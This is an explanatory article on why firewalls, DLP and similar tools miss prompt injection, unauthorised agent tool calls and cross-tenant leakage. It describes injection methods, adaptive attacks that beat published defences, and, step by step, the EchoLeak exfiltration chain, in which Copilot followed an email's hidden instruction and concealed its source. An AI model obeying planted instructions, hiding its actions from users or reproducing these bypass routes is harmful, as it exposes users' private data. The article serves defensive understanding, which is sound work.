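# Prompt injection, agent tool-call authorisation and cross-tenant leakage: why conventional data security tools miss them, and what can enforce against them

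## What data security tools inspect and how an AI agent moves data

Data security tools, such as firewalls, web filters and data loss prevention, are the software and network equipment that organisations use to keep information away from people who should not have it. Engineers designed most of them before AI assistants existed, to check people's files, emails and website logins against rules. An AI assistant connected to a company's systems works with the same material but moves it differently. Software gathers text from several places into one sequence, a language model (a program that generates text in response to text) processes it, and the model's output can trigger further actions.

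Security vendors, journalists and some researchers argue that conventional data security tools cannot cope with hidden instructions that a model follows, actions by an AI agent that nobody authorised, or leaks of one customer's data to another. Whether they are right depends on what the tools check and on the route the data takes.

### Where the tools sit

Security staff sort data by its state. Data at rest is in storage, such as on a disk, in a database or in a mailbox. Data in motion is crossing a network. Data in use is open in a program, like a spreadsheet on a screen or a paragraph on the clipboard. Most tools have a fixed position from which they can inspect data in only some of these states.

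A firewall sits between networks, typically an office network and the internet. A traditional firewall reads the addresses on each packet, tracks open connections, and passes or drops packets by rule. A next-generation firewall also identifies the application behind the traffic, blocks intrusions and filters web content, according to *Modern Approaches to Network Access Security* (2024), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with the FBI and agencies in New Zealand and Canada. A secure web gateway, which is narrower, sits between users and the internet and filters the web addresses they visit.

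Most web traffic is encrypted, so a gateway that checks only the address misses the content. CISA's *TIC 3.0 Security Capabilities Catalog* (2023), a list of protections for US federal agencies, describes the usual remedy, "break and inspect", in which a proxy ends the encrypted connection, checks the plain text, re-encrypts it and sends it on. The catalog also lists filters that treat websites differently depending on their category, such as banking or medical, and their reputation.

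A cloud access security broker (CASB) applies a company's rules to software that the company rents over the web. The security vendor Tenable's article *Detecting AI Security Risks Requires Specialized Tools* places the CASB between the user and the software's provider. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) runs on the laptop or server. It combines records of events on the device with network events, and alerts staff when the combination looks malicious.

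Data loss prevention (DLP) software looks for sensitive data in files, messages and network traffic, and blocks or logs its transfer. It can run in more than one place, and CISA's catalog lists it under six headings: files, email, web traffic, chat and meetings, data protection, and services.

These tools are not being phased out. In June 2026, CISA's newest guidance still relied on web gateways, CASBs and next-generation firewalls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New CISA Guide Helps Agencies Adopt SASE For Zero Trust*, but their location had changed. Federal agencies used to route all internet traffic through a few central access points, and can now spread the checks out, mostly in the cloud.

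### How DLP matches sensitive data

The most common method is pattern matching. Purview, Microsoft's data protection suite, searches for keywords and for regular expressions, which describe the format of text, such as sixteen digits in groups of four. It then runs a validation function and looks for supporting evidence near the match. Sixteen digits alone might be a part number, but if they also pass the checksum (an arithmetic test) for card numbers and appear next to an expiry date, they are probably a card number. Microsoft's training material describes keywords and checksums as supporting evidence, with confidence levels to refine the result. Purview also uses machine learning to classify content, so DLP is no longer just keyword search.

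Fingerprinting works for standard documents. An administrator uploads a blank form, such as a patent template, and Purview computes a hash from its wording, a short code that can't be turned back into the original. DLP then looks for outgoing documents with the same underlying text. The administrator can require an exact match, which fails on the smallest deviation, or accept a partial match of between 30 and 90 percent. Even so, Microsoft says the method does not detect documents that lack some of the form's original text, password-protected files, files that contain only images, or files over 4 megabytes.

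The third method works only if a person or an automatic rule has already classified the document. A sensitivity label such as "Confidential" is stored in the metadata of a file or email. Microsoft's *Learn about sensitivity labels* says the label is in clear text, so other companies' software can read it, and stays with the file wherever the file goes. The label can also trigger encryption.

A DLP rule can consider who is sending the data and where it is going, as well as whether it is sensitive. One of Microsoft's examples is an email containing 95 US social security numbers sent to a recipient outside the organisation. Another rule might stop most staff from sending patents but exempt the legal department. When a rule matches, the software can warn the user, block the transfer, or block it unless the user types in a justification.

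These methods all depend on the form in which information appears, which is a weakness when a language model rewrites the text. A two-sentence summary of a patent application contains none of the template's wording. A label is attached to a file, so a sentence copied out of the file doesn't carry it. Tenable points out that a person could get past a traditional DLP filter by writing a prompt in another language or in Morse code. This is a fair criticism of keyword rules, but less fair of a product that combines several methods.

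### One request through an AI assistant

In this example, a software provider hosts an assistant in its own cloud and sells it to many companies. Each company is a tenant, one of several customers on the same system. An account manager at one tenant has connected the assistant to a work mailbox, the company's file store and its customer database. A hotel chain that buys from the company has just written about renewing its contract. The account manager asks the assistant what the hotel chain wants and whether the contract allows it, and requests an update to the chain's record.

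The request goes below the provider's instructions in the context window, the single sequence of text that the model reads each time it runs. The model has no mailbox access and can only generate text, so it generates a tool call, a structured request to run a function, in this case a mail search for the hotel chain's name. Ordinary software outside the model runs the search with the account manager's permissions and adds the email it finds to the context window. Then the model runs again on the longer text. An agent is a language model in a loop like this, able to call tools and act on their results.

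Developers once had to write a separate connection for each tool. Many now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to external tools and data. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of agent designs, says companies need authentication, audit logs and lists of permitted tools for such connectors.

For the contract, the assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Search software finds the passages in the file store that best fit the question and adds them to the context window too. The model receives a few paragraphs rather than the whole file, so it doesn't get the file's label or list of permitted readers unless the developers have arranged to include them, as some have. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Primer* describes a DLP policy for Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, that checks a file for a label and keeps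 the file's content out of Copilot's answers if the label is on the administrator's list.

The context window now holds the provider's instructions, the account manager's question, an outsider's email and several contract clauses. The model receives all of this as one run of text. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes tool results as a third channel into the model, alongside the operator's instructions and the user's messages, and says an adversary can control it. In this example, anyone who has the account manager's email address can write into that channel. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that tool outputs carry no label showing how far to trust them, and traces nearly all the attacks in its tool category to that omission.

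The model generates a second tool call containing new text for the hotel chain's record, and the surrounding software writes that text to the database. The model then runs one last time to produce the answer that appears on the account manager's screen. The whole exchange might take ten seconds.

Very little of it passes the company's own checkpoints:

| Step | Route of the data | Conventional checks in position |
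|---|---|---|
| Account manager types the request | Laptop to provider's cloud | Endpoint tools, web gateway, CASB, DLP on web traffic |
| Mail search | Mail service to provider's cloud | Login and permissions at the mail service |
| Retrieval of contract clauses | File store to provider's cloud | File permissions; labels, if the assistant honours them |
| Model generates a tool call | Inside the provider's cloud | None that the company runs |
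| Update of the record | Provider's cloud to customer database | Login, permissions and logs at the database |
| Answer | Provider's cloud to laptop | Endpoint tools, web gateway, CASB, DLP on web traffic |

Details vary by product. Some CASBs connect directly to mail and file services and can log what the assistant fetches there. Microsoft has extended Purview to Copilot and to web traffic bound for outside services such as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, so a company can already stop an employee from pasting card numbers into a chatbot. But the company has no security tools for the step in the middle of the table, where the model turns text into an action.

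The order of these steps is also hard to know in advance. CrowdStrike's *Data Leakage*, from another security vendor, describes an agent that consults a customer database, a payment service, a document system and a data warehouse in one conversation, deciding which to use as it goes. The article calls the resulting data flows nearly impossible to predict or audit beforehand. That overstates the problem for the account manager's assistant, which can only move data among the three systems it has access to. But nobody has written down which movements among them are normal.

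A company's security tools can miss an AI agent even when it runs on an employee's laptop. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved agents on company computers, compares ways to find them. Discovery through a web proxy or a CASB does not find models that run locally. A software inventory lists installed products, but it misses agents that came without an installer and does not show whether anyone uses the listed products. Microsoft's endpoint product now identifies agents from their running processes, which partly solves these problems. Security staff still cannot tell from this detection why an agent made a particular tool call.

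A tool that can see an agent's traffic may still be unable to interpret it. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) considers a hijacked agent on a high-performance computing cluster that has valid credentials and sends data to a language model service over encrypted connections. Traditional DLP and intrusion detection have difficulty interpreting that traffic. Break and inspect would remove the encryption on machines the organisation controls, but the software would still have to find something wrong in a long text of mixed origin, sent by a legitimate program to a service it normally uses.

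### The claim

Sources differ on why conventional tools fall short. Techzine's *Why traditional security can't protect your enterprise against AI threats* argues that security controls cannot audit a model's reasoning, so they cannot check why it took an action, and calls them "tragically unsuited" to preventing prompt injection. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) argues that traditional security models cover code and data, and that prompts are neither in the classical sense. CrowdStrike's *How to Stop AI-Driven Data Loss* says the older tools remain essential but were not designed for AI. CrowdStrike and Tenable both sell security products, so their claims need checking. Tenable's case against the CASB is also mostly about badly configured AI platforms, which is a separate problem.

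The claim is that conventional data security tools do not address prompt injection, unauthorised tool calls by agents, or leakage between tenants, because they base decisions on what the data looks like, where it is going and whose account is sending it. Identifying these threats requires knowing which text caused an action, whether anyone asked for it, and whose data is in shared state.

In a prompt injection attack, a model follows instructions that an attacker has put in its input. This is possible because, as *Attestation is All You Need* notes, language models do not inherently separate trusted instructions from hostile content in data. The attacker may type the instructions directly or, in the indirect form, plant them in something the model will read later, such as the hotel chain's email.

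An agent makes an unauthorised tool call when it uses valid credentials for a purpose nobody approved, such as exporting the entire customer database when the account manager wanted one record changed. If an attacker steered the agent into the call, the agent is a confused deputy, the standard term for a program that has legitimate authority and is induced to use it by someone who lacks that authority.

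Cross-tenant leakage occurs when one company's data reaches another through a component the provider runs for both, such as a search index, a store of past conversations or a cache of partly processed text. It can happen even when every user is correctly logged in and nobody sends a file.

"Content, destination and identity" slightly simplifies what conventional tools cover. CISA's catalog also includes behavioural baselining, which records how users and programs normally act so that staff can notice unusual behaviour, and access controls that take account of current risk. It also includes the goal of protecting tenants of shared services from malicious actors inside and outside the provider, but doesn't specify how.

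The words "do not address" are more ambiguous. The more defensible reading is that conventional tools stop such an attack only when it also breaks a rule about content, destination or identity. If a planted instruction makes the assistant email a list of card numbers to a stranger through the company's mail system, an ordinary DLP rule can block the message, regardless of why the assistant sent it. It would therefore be false to say that the tools never stop these attacks. But if the instruction tells the assistant to change the bank account number in the hotel chain's record, the data is of a normal kind, it goes to the usual database, and the assistant's account has permission to write there, so the attack breaks none of these rules.

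## Prompt injection and why filters do not reliably catch it

The planted instruction to change the hotel chain's bank account number was harmful because its author had no authority over the customer database and the assistant followed it anyway. Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection in 2022, defines it as an attack on applications built on language models. The application matters because it may turn a model's bad text into a payment or a deleted file, whereas a model alone can only produce the text.

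### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. A visitor to a shop's support chatbot might type a message telling it to disregard the shop's rules and approve a refund. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants the instruction in an email, a web page or a code comment, and so needs no account on the system. The victim is usually a user who asked for something harmless. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 37 papers on attacks, 17 on the direct form and 20 on the indirect one. It also describes a supply-chain form, in which the attacker plants text in a retrieval database or in a model's training data.

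Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though people often confuse the two. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get past limits set by the model's maker, typically to obtain something like weapon-making instructions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, which work against the model's designer, from prompt injections, which work against the user. (Direct injection fits this distinction awkwardly, since there the user is attacking the company that deployed the model.) Jailbreaks usually aim at content that is harmful wherever it appears, so a filter can look for it. Injected instructions are harder to filter because they call for actions that users request every day, such as sending emails, changing calendars and deleting files.

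### Why SQL injection had a cure

Willison named the attack by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query many databases. Suppose a website has a search box for customer names, and a careless program pastes whatever the visitor types into an SQL command, between two quotation marks. If the visitor types a name, the database searches for it, but if they type a quotation mark followed by more SQL, the quotation mark ends the name early and the database runs the rest as a command, perhaps one that deletes a table.

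Parameterised queries solved SQL injection, where better recognition of malicious input had not, as Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. The program first sends the database a command with a placeholder for the name. It supplies the name only after the database has parsed that command and settled which parts of it are instructions. The database then treats the name as a value to compare, whatever characters it contains, including quotation marks.

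This works because SQL has a grammar, and the database's parser applies it the same way every time. A language model has no such parser. The application can insert markers to show where the operator's instructions end and an email begins, but the markers are more text in the same sequence. Wang and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to this lack of privilege isolation, which lets untrusted text imitate trusted text. Training can make a model more likely to treat the markers as boundaries, but does not guarantee that it will. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements by Zverev and colleagues, who found that current models do not usably separate instructions from data, and that neither prompting nor fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) reliably makes them do so.

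Even with a better marker, the assistant would face a problem that databases don't have. A database only compares the name with other names. The account manager's assistant has to interpret the email, because it was asked what the hotel chain wants and the answer is in the email's requests. Users may also want an agent to act on what it reads, for instance by following a project's configuration file. Wang and colleagues call these context-dependent tasks. They found that many defences do well on existing benchmarks by suppressing outside text, but fail when the task depends on that text. A filter that removed every instruction from incoming email would be safe, but it would make the assistant much less useful for reading email.

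### An email with nothing to match

Suppose the hotel chain's email mentions that the company has changed banks and that its record should now show a new account number. A malware scanner looks for dangerous attachments and a link filter checks web addresses, but the email contains neither. Sender authentication checks whether the message came from the domain it claims, and the email passes if the attacker has broken into a real mailbox there. DLP software has nothing to flag, since a customer's account number is ordinary in incoming mail. The hotel chain could honestly send the same email, word for word.

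Finance departments already get fraudulent emails like this. A careful clerk phones the hotel chain before changing anything, because they know that a request in an email isn't an order from the boss. An email scanner can't give an assistant that knowledge about authority, because the email doesn't contain it.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested attacks of this kind on a large scale in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* They ran a public contest on a platform owned by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, and chose harmful actions close to what the agent was already doing. In one scenario, a user asks for urgent emails, and a fake marketing email tells the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read, which is an ordinary tool call, and to leave it out of the summary. The user then misses the deadline.

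Most attacks in the contest had to make the agent carry out the action and then give a final answer that showed no sign of it. Many agents log their tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. Users may therefore not notice an attack, so security staff may not receive a complaint.

Some injections leave traces that software can find. Attackers have hidden instructions in text that people can't see on the page, or in Base64, a scheme that writes data as letters and digits. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 27 concealed the instruction in some way. A scanner can flag invisible text, and it can decode Base64 if its developers anticipated it, but it can't match words in text it cannot decode. In an August 2026 case involving Grok, xAI's assistant, the scanned text was encrypted. If such text is decrypted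 later, the scan has already happened.

### Defences that work on the text or the model

The most common add-on is an injection classifier, a second model that labels text as safe or unsafe before the main model reads it or after it answers. Developers typically fine-tune a small language model on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. Classifiers are popular because a company can install one without changing the main model.

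But a classifier has to judge text without information about who has authority over what. Nasr and colleagues got past one with a note saying that, under company policy, anyone who reschedules a meeting must delete a temporary file. Some companies might really have that policy. A stricter classifier would catch more such notes, but it would also flag many legitimate ones. If a company receives 100,000 messages a day and the classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of them, staff must deal with 1,000 false alarms a day.

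A detector can score well on benchmarks and still miss many attacks. Narisetty and colleagues describe tests of a detector called Attention Tracker, which got a perfect score on standard benchmarks by the usual overall measure but missed 69 percent of attacks on another test. When researchers then added only separator characters to the attacks, it missed all of them. A large language model used as a guard has an extra weakness, because an attacker can inject instructions into the guard too.

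Another approach changes the text that the main model receives. Spotlighting adds special markers to distinguish trusted from untrusted text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the user's instruction comes last. Both add little overhead, but they rest on the assumption that injection succeeds because the model loses track of the user's task. An attacker can get around them by presenting the harmful action as a step the task requires.

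Developers can also train the main model to resist injections. An instruction hierarchy trains the model to rank instructions by source, with the operator's above the user's and the user's above anything in a tool result. StruQ and MetaSecAlign, two research systems, train a model on examples of injections so that it learns to ignore them. A trained model can use the whole conversation to judge an instruction, which a small classifier often can't. But training only makes the model more likely to resist an injection, and old attacks can still succeed. On GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model trained with an instruction hierarchy, existing attacks scored 0.68 and 0.75 out of 1 on two benchmarks in tests that Narisetty and colleagues cite.

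A few defences rely on a secret. Data Sentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a secret word and ignore the incoming text. If the model doesn't repeat the word, the text has probably overridden that instruction. MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request with a request for a summary in the second run. A tool call that appears in both runs probably came from the outside text, since only the first run included the user's request. Both tests depend on the attacker not planning for them.

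### Attackers who know the defence

Researchers had usually tested such defences against a fixed list of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues argued that this was weak evidence of how a defence would perform against an attacker who had studied it, so they tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, which are tailored to each defence.

Their automated attacks ran in a loop in which software proposed candidate texts, tried them against the defended model, scored the results, and used the best texts to produce the next batch. In the search version, a language model rewrote promising candidates. In the reinforcement learning version, the attacking model also updated its own weights whenever a candidate did well. A third version used the target model's internal calculations to work out which words to change, though the researchers found this unreliable. They also held an online contest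 with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they picked the method they thought most likely to work.

| Defence | Approach | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| RPO (jailbreaks) | Adds an optimised protective prompt | 96–98% |
| StruQ | Trains the model | Every case tested |
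| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | Trains the model | 100% |
| Protect AI | Classifier | Above 90% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | Above 90% |
| Model Armor | Classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret word | Every case tested |
| MELON | Second run with a hidden prompt | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

The same defences had stopped nearly all fixed attacks. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching let through as few as 1 percent of attacks on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with injections, and MetaSecAlign reported 2 percent. The attack on MELON that reached 95 percent used knowledge of how the defence works. The attackers told the model to disregard the harmful instructions if it was only producing a summary, so the tool call never appeared in the second run.

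Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous conditions, with no tight limit on computing power. The search against the classifiers used each classifier's confidence score after every try, which a real attacker emailing a company would rarely see. The percentages also describe attacks after many rounds of refinement, so they are much higher than the chance that one email works. Because the researchers used different tests for different defences, the table is not evidence that PIGuard is better than MetaSecAlign.

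The human contest partly answers this objection. Participants had only limited feedback, yet they produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 69 on MELON. On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69 percent, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A single attacker would do worse than hundreds of people combined, but once one person finds a text that works, others can copy it.

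The attacks still got past every combination of classifiers tested. Nasr and colleagues nevertheless recommend keeping classifiers as one layer of protection, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Like a spam filter, a classifier that blocks past attacks is useful, but it isn't reliable enough to justify giving an agent access to a company's payment system.

### What current models score

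These defences were mostly research systems or add-ons. The large developers have kept training their own models against injection, and they publish test results in system cards, which describe a model's safety tests.

Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports some of the best figures so far, and also shows how much they depend on the attacker. Gray Swan built a benchmark of 1,804 attacks, chosen from contest entries because they worked across many models. Against Fable 5.1, an attacker succeeded 0.1 percent of the time with one attempt and 1.0 percent with fifteen. With fifteen attempts, the rate was 9.2 percent for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24 and 53 percent for most others. But nobody had tailored these attacks to Fable 5.1.

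For coding tasks, Anthropic also used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which learns from its attempts. Gray Swan trained it against earlier Claude models on 40 scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios on the newer models. Against Fable 5.1, 9.26 percent of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 31 of the 40 scenarios. On the coding part of the fixed benchmark, attackers given fifteen attempts succeeded 0.3 percent of the time. The scenarios differ, so this isn't a clean comparison, but Shade's success rate was about thirty times higher, as Nasr and colleagues would predict.

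The two tests rank the models differently. Claude Opus 5 did worse than Fable 5.1 on the fixed benchmark, where attacks on it had a 4.8 percent success rate after fifteen attempts. It did much better against Shade, which succeeded in 2.68 percent of attempts. When Claude Sonnet 5 was tested in the same way, attacks succeeded in 0.3 percent of attempts and 7 of the 40 scenarios. A company that chose a coding agent from the benchmark results alone could pick the model that is easier for a determined attacker to hijack.

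Anthropic's card also gives a rare measurement of what a classifier adds to a trained model. Anthropic runs "probes" that inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. With probes on, Shade's success rate against Fable 5.1 fell from 9.26 to 2.05 percent of attempts. The number of scenarios in which it succeeded within 200 tries fell from 31 to 18, which is still almost half of those tested.

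OpenAI reports its results as the share of attacks resisted. GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99 percent on direct injection and 97.13 percent on indirect injection in October 2026, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. The indirect injection score is the relevant one for an agent that reads other people's emails. It isn't comparable with Anthropic's figures because the companies use different attacks. Both companies described successor models in November 2026, in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

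Newer models aren't always more resistant. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises Anthropic for putting a reassuring headline over results showing that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and notes comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Resistance also depends on the task. VentureBeat compared results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the first attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases, or 57.1 percent with safeguards on.

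### How risk grows with repeated attempts

An attack success rate for one attempt is hard to interpret if the attacker can try again. Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025, at several numbers of attempts. Narisetty and colleagues report that in coding tasks attacked with Shade, attackers succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred.

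If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.953¹⁰, or about 38 percent. In a hundred attempts, it would be 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰, or about 99 percent. The measured figures are lower, and much lower at a hundred attempts. So the attempts are correlated, meaning that an attacker who has already failed many times at a scenario is less likely than average to succeed on the next try.

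The most likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If each attempt succeeded 7.5 percent of the time in 63 percent of scenarios and never in the rest, the results would be close to the real numbers.

| Attempts | Measured | If attempts were independent | In the made-up mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

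Real scenarios surely vary more gradually than this, and a better attack could break the ones that held. Still, the calculation shows that repetition doesn't make every attack succeed, so Narisetty and colleagues somewhat overstate the risk when they describe the failure probability as climbing "toward certainty". But in the scenarios that can be broken, a low success rate for one attempt gives little protection, because in this mixture an attacker with a hundred tries almost always gets in.

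Success rates also depend on the type of attacker. In the Gray Swan contest, the same Opus 4.5 was the most resistant of 13 models, with 0.5 percent of attempts succeeding, about a tenth of Shade's rate. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least resistant, at 8.5 percent. The 464 contestants included beginners, and most attacks had to stay hidden as well as succeed. Dziemian and colleagues also counted all of the roughly 272,000 attempts, although contestants submitted only about 68,000 for judging. The 8,648 successes are about 3 percent of attempts and 13 percent of submissions, both correct figures that give very different impressions of the danger.

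### Whether a lower rate is enough

Developers can fairly reply that this understates their progress, because a lower success rate means fewer incidents. Anthropic points out that Shade's conditions favour the attacker. A real attacker usually doesn't know the exact setup and can't practise on it, and repeated attempts increase the risk of detection. Dziemian and colleagues likewise treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, since contestants could read the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Companies also accept imperfect protection elsewhere, and keep using spam filters even though some spam gets through.

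This reply holds for ordinary, low-value attacks. If an agent's worst possible mistake is a poor summary, cutting successful injections from one in ten to one in a thousand is probably enough. The argument weakens as the agent's permissions grow, because a single success may be enough to send out private data. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed this without any action from the user.

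Attackers can also send one attack to many targets instead of retrying a single target. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, which compromises every agent that follows its hidden instruction. At a success rate of 0.1 percent, that is one compromised inbox on average. But the outcomes are correlated here too. If the thousand assistants run the same model with similar settings, a given text will tend to fail on nearly all of them or work on many. An attacker can test texts privately on a copy of the assistant and send only the one that works.

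Narisetty and colleagues write that such a defence "reduces incidents; it does not bound them." They claim only that no classifier or trained model can guarantee it will refuse, not that all of them fail. In August 2025, the security expert Bruce Schneier said, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The best success rates have improved since then, but no developer has published a figure that amounts to a guarantee. OpenAI considers the problem unlikely ever to be fully solved.

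This makes the model's resistance a poor last line of defence for an agent with access to anything valuable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at institutions including Google, NVIDIA and several universities, recommends treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing security in the system around it. Policy checks on tool calls do this, as does CaMeL, a design that restricts actions based on where their data came from. Such checks can block a change to the hotel chain's bank details even if the email has fooled the model.

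## How injected instructions send data out through permitted channels

An attacker who wants to steal data has to get it out of the company. An AI assistant can often send it through a connection that the company or the assistant's provider already allows.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives three conditions that together let an attacker use an agent to steal data: the agent can read private data, it reads content an attacker could have written, and it can communicate with the outside world. The account manager's assistant can read the company's contracts, and it reads email from strangers. It is harder to tell whether the assistant can communicate outward, because Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, even one that only loads an image or shows the user a link to click.

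A web request can carry data because the server receives the full address requested. Websites commonly log these addresses, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains. If an agent requests an address on the attacker's server with a customer's name added to the end, the attacker can read the name in the log, even if the server sends nothing back.

### What an assistant loses without each condition

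Theft needs all three conditions, so removing any one of them prevents it. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) works through the cost for an email assistant:

| What developers remove | What the assistant can still do | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Read and answer email from trusted senders | Help with messages from strangers, such as new customers |
| Private data | Work in a test environment with no real mailbox | Nearly everything an email assistant is for |
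| Free outward communication | Read all email and draft replies | Automatic replies to anyone outside a trusted list, unless a person approves each one |

Meta's rule is that an agent should have at most two of the three properties in one session, unless a person or some other reliable check supervises it. Meta defines the last property more broadly than Willison does, to include changing things as well as communicating. The rule therefore covers the change to the hotel chain's bank details, even though no data leaves the company. Meta concedes that users may approve a warning without reading it, and that human approval works badly for background tasks.

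OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional ChatGPT setting that closes most of the routes for sending data out. The setting limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, stops ChatGPT from fetching images from the web, and turns off agent mode, file downloads and Deep Research, a feature that reads many sources and writes a report. An instruction hidden in an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong, and apps that an administrator leaves switched on may still let data out. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says most users don't need the setting. Most people who connect a mailbox to ChatGPT are therefore relying on ChatGPT's other protections.

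Vendors usually block a route for sending data out only after someone reports a leak. Willison lists such reports against ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack, GitHub Copilot Chat and many other products since April 2023, and says vendors promptly fixed almost all of the flaws, mostly by blocking the route used. The models could still follow planted instructions after these fixes. If users combine tools from several makers through MCP, no single vendor can block every route.

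### EchoLeak, control by control

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot discovered by Aim Labs, a security company's research group. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how it worked. The attacker only had to send an employee an email. "Zero-click" means that the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, but they did have to ask Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email. To make this more likely, the researchers wrote one long email with sections on different workplace topics, such as onboarding and leave, so that it would match many questions.

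The email told Copilot to find the most sensitive information in its context window and put it into a web address. Microsoft had several protections against this.

The first, an injection classifier, checked the incoming email. The researchers got past it by writing their instructions as if to the employee, without mentioning Copilot or AI, so the email resembled ordinary office correspondence.

Link-removal software then checked Copilot's answer for links to outside websites. Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, which uses punctuation to mark links, headings and images. A Markdown link usually has the address directly after the link text, but it can instead have a short label there, with the address given elsewhere in the document. The software recognised only the usual form, so links with labels got through. The attack still needed the user to click a link, but the label form also works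 for images, which browsers load automatically.

The browser checked the image's address against a content security policy, a list of domains from which a web page may load material. The attacker's server wasn't on Copilot's list, so the browser blocked the request. The researchers then had to look for a way to send the data through a domain that was on the list.

Two of Microsoft's own services could fetch material from another address on request. SharePoint, which companies use to share documents, required the employee to accept an invitation to the attacker's site first. Microsoft Teams, the chat and meetings product, had no such requirement. The browser requested the image from Teams, and Teams requested it from the attacker's server, using an address that contained the stolen text. The content security policy allowed the browser's request because it went to Microsoft, and such a policy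 doesn't control what a permitted server does next.

Copilot normally cites the documents it used, which might have alerted the employee. The email included an instruction not to mention the email itself, and Copilot complied.

The controls checked the wording of the email, the form of a link or the domain of a request, but none checked whether an outsider's email should be able to direct Copilot to the company's private data. Ravia calls such access an "LLM scope violation" and compares it to a program with few privileges using a more privileged one to reach protected files, which makes Copilot a confused deputy. To prevent it, software would have to track where each piece of text came from.

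Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, expect that a stricter domain list would have stopped the leak, and so would a proxy that loads only images with signed addresses. They expect that separating outside text from trusted text in the prompt would have failed, as would scanning outgoing traffic for personal data. These are predictions, because they did not reproduce the attack, and they contradict themselves on one other defence. They say in a table that using only internal sources by default would not stop the leak, but in the text that EchoLeak fails if Copilot never uses email from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. The text is surely right, since Copilot can't follow instructions in an email it doesn't read.

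### Four months to fix, and two severity scores

According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Aim Labs built a working attack in January 2025 and privately reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft had started working on a fix by April and finished it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft and Aim Labs made the flaw public on June 11.

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5. According to the record at GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, both considered the attack easy to carry out over a network without an account or any action by the victim, and both rated the loss of confidentiality as high. But Microsoft judged that the attack reached beyond the vulnerable component into other systems, and NVD did not. Under the scoring formula, that judgment alone would raise NVD's score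 to 8.6. The rest of the gap comes from Microsoft's view that an attacker could also alter some data.

Nobody has reported a real attack that used EchoLeak. Microsoft said in its disclosure that there had been none, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and CISA recorded no exploitation three days after the announcement. Microsoft's statement is good evidence because the company ran the servers that relayed the requests. Customers would have found it hard to check, and Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack.

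### ShadowLeak and the provider's servers

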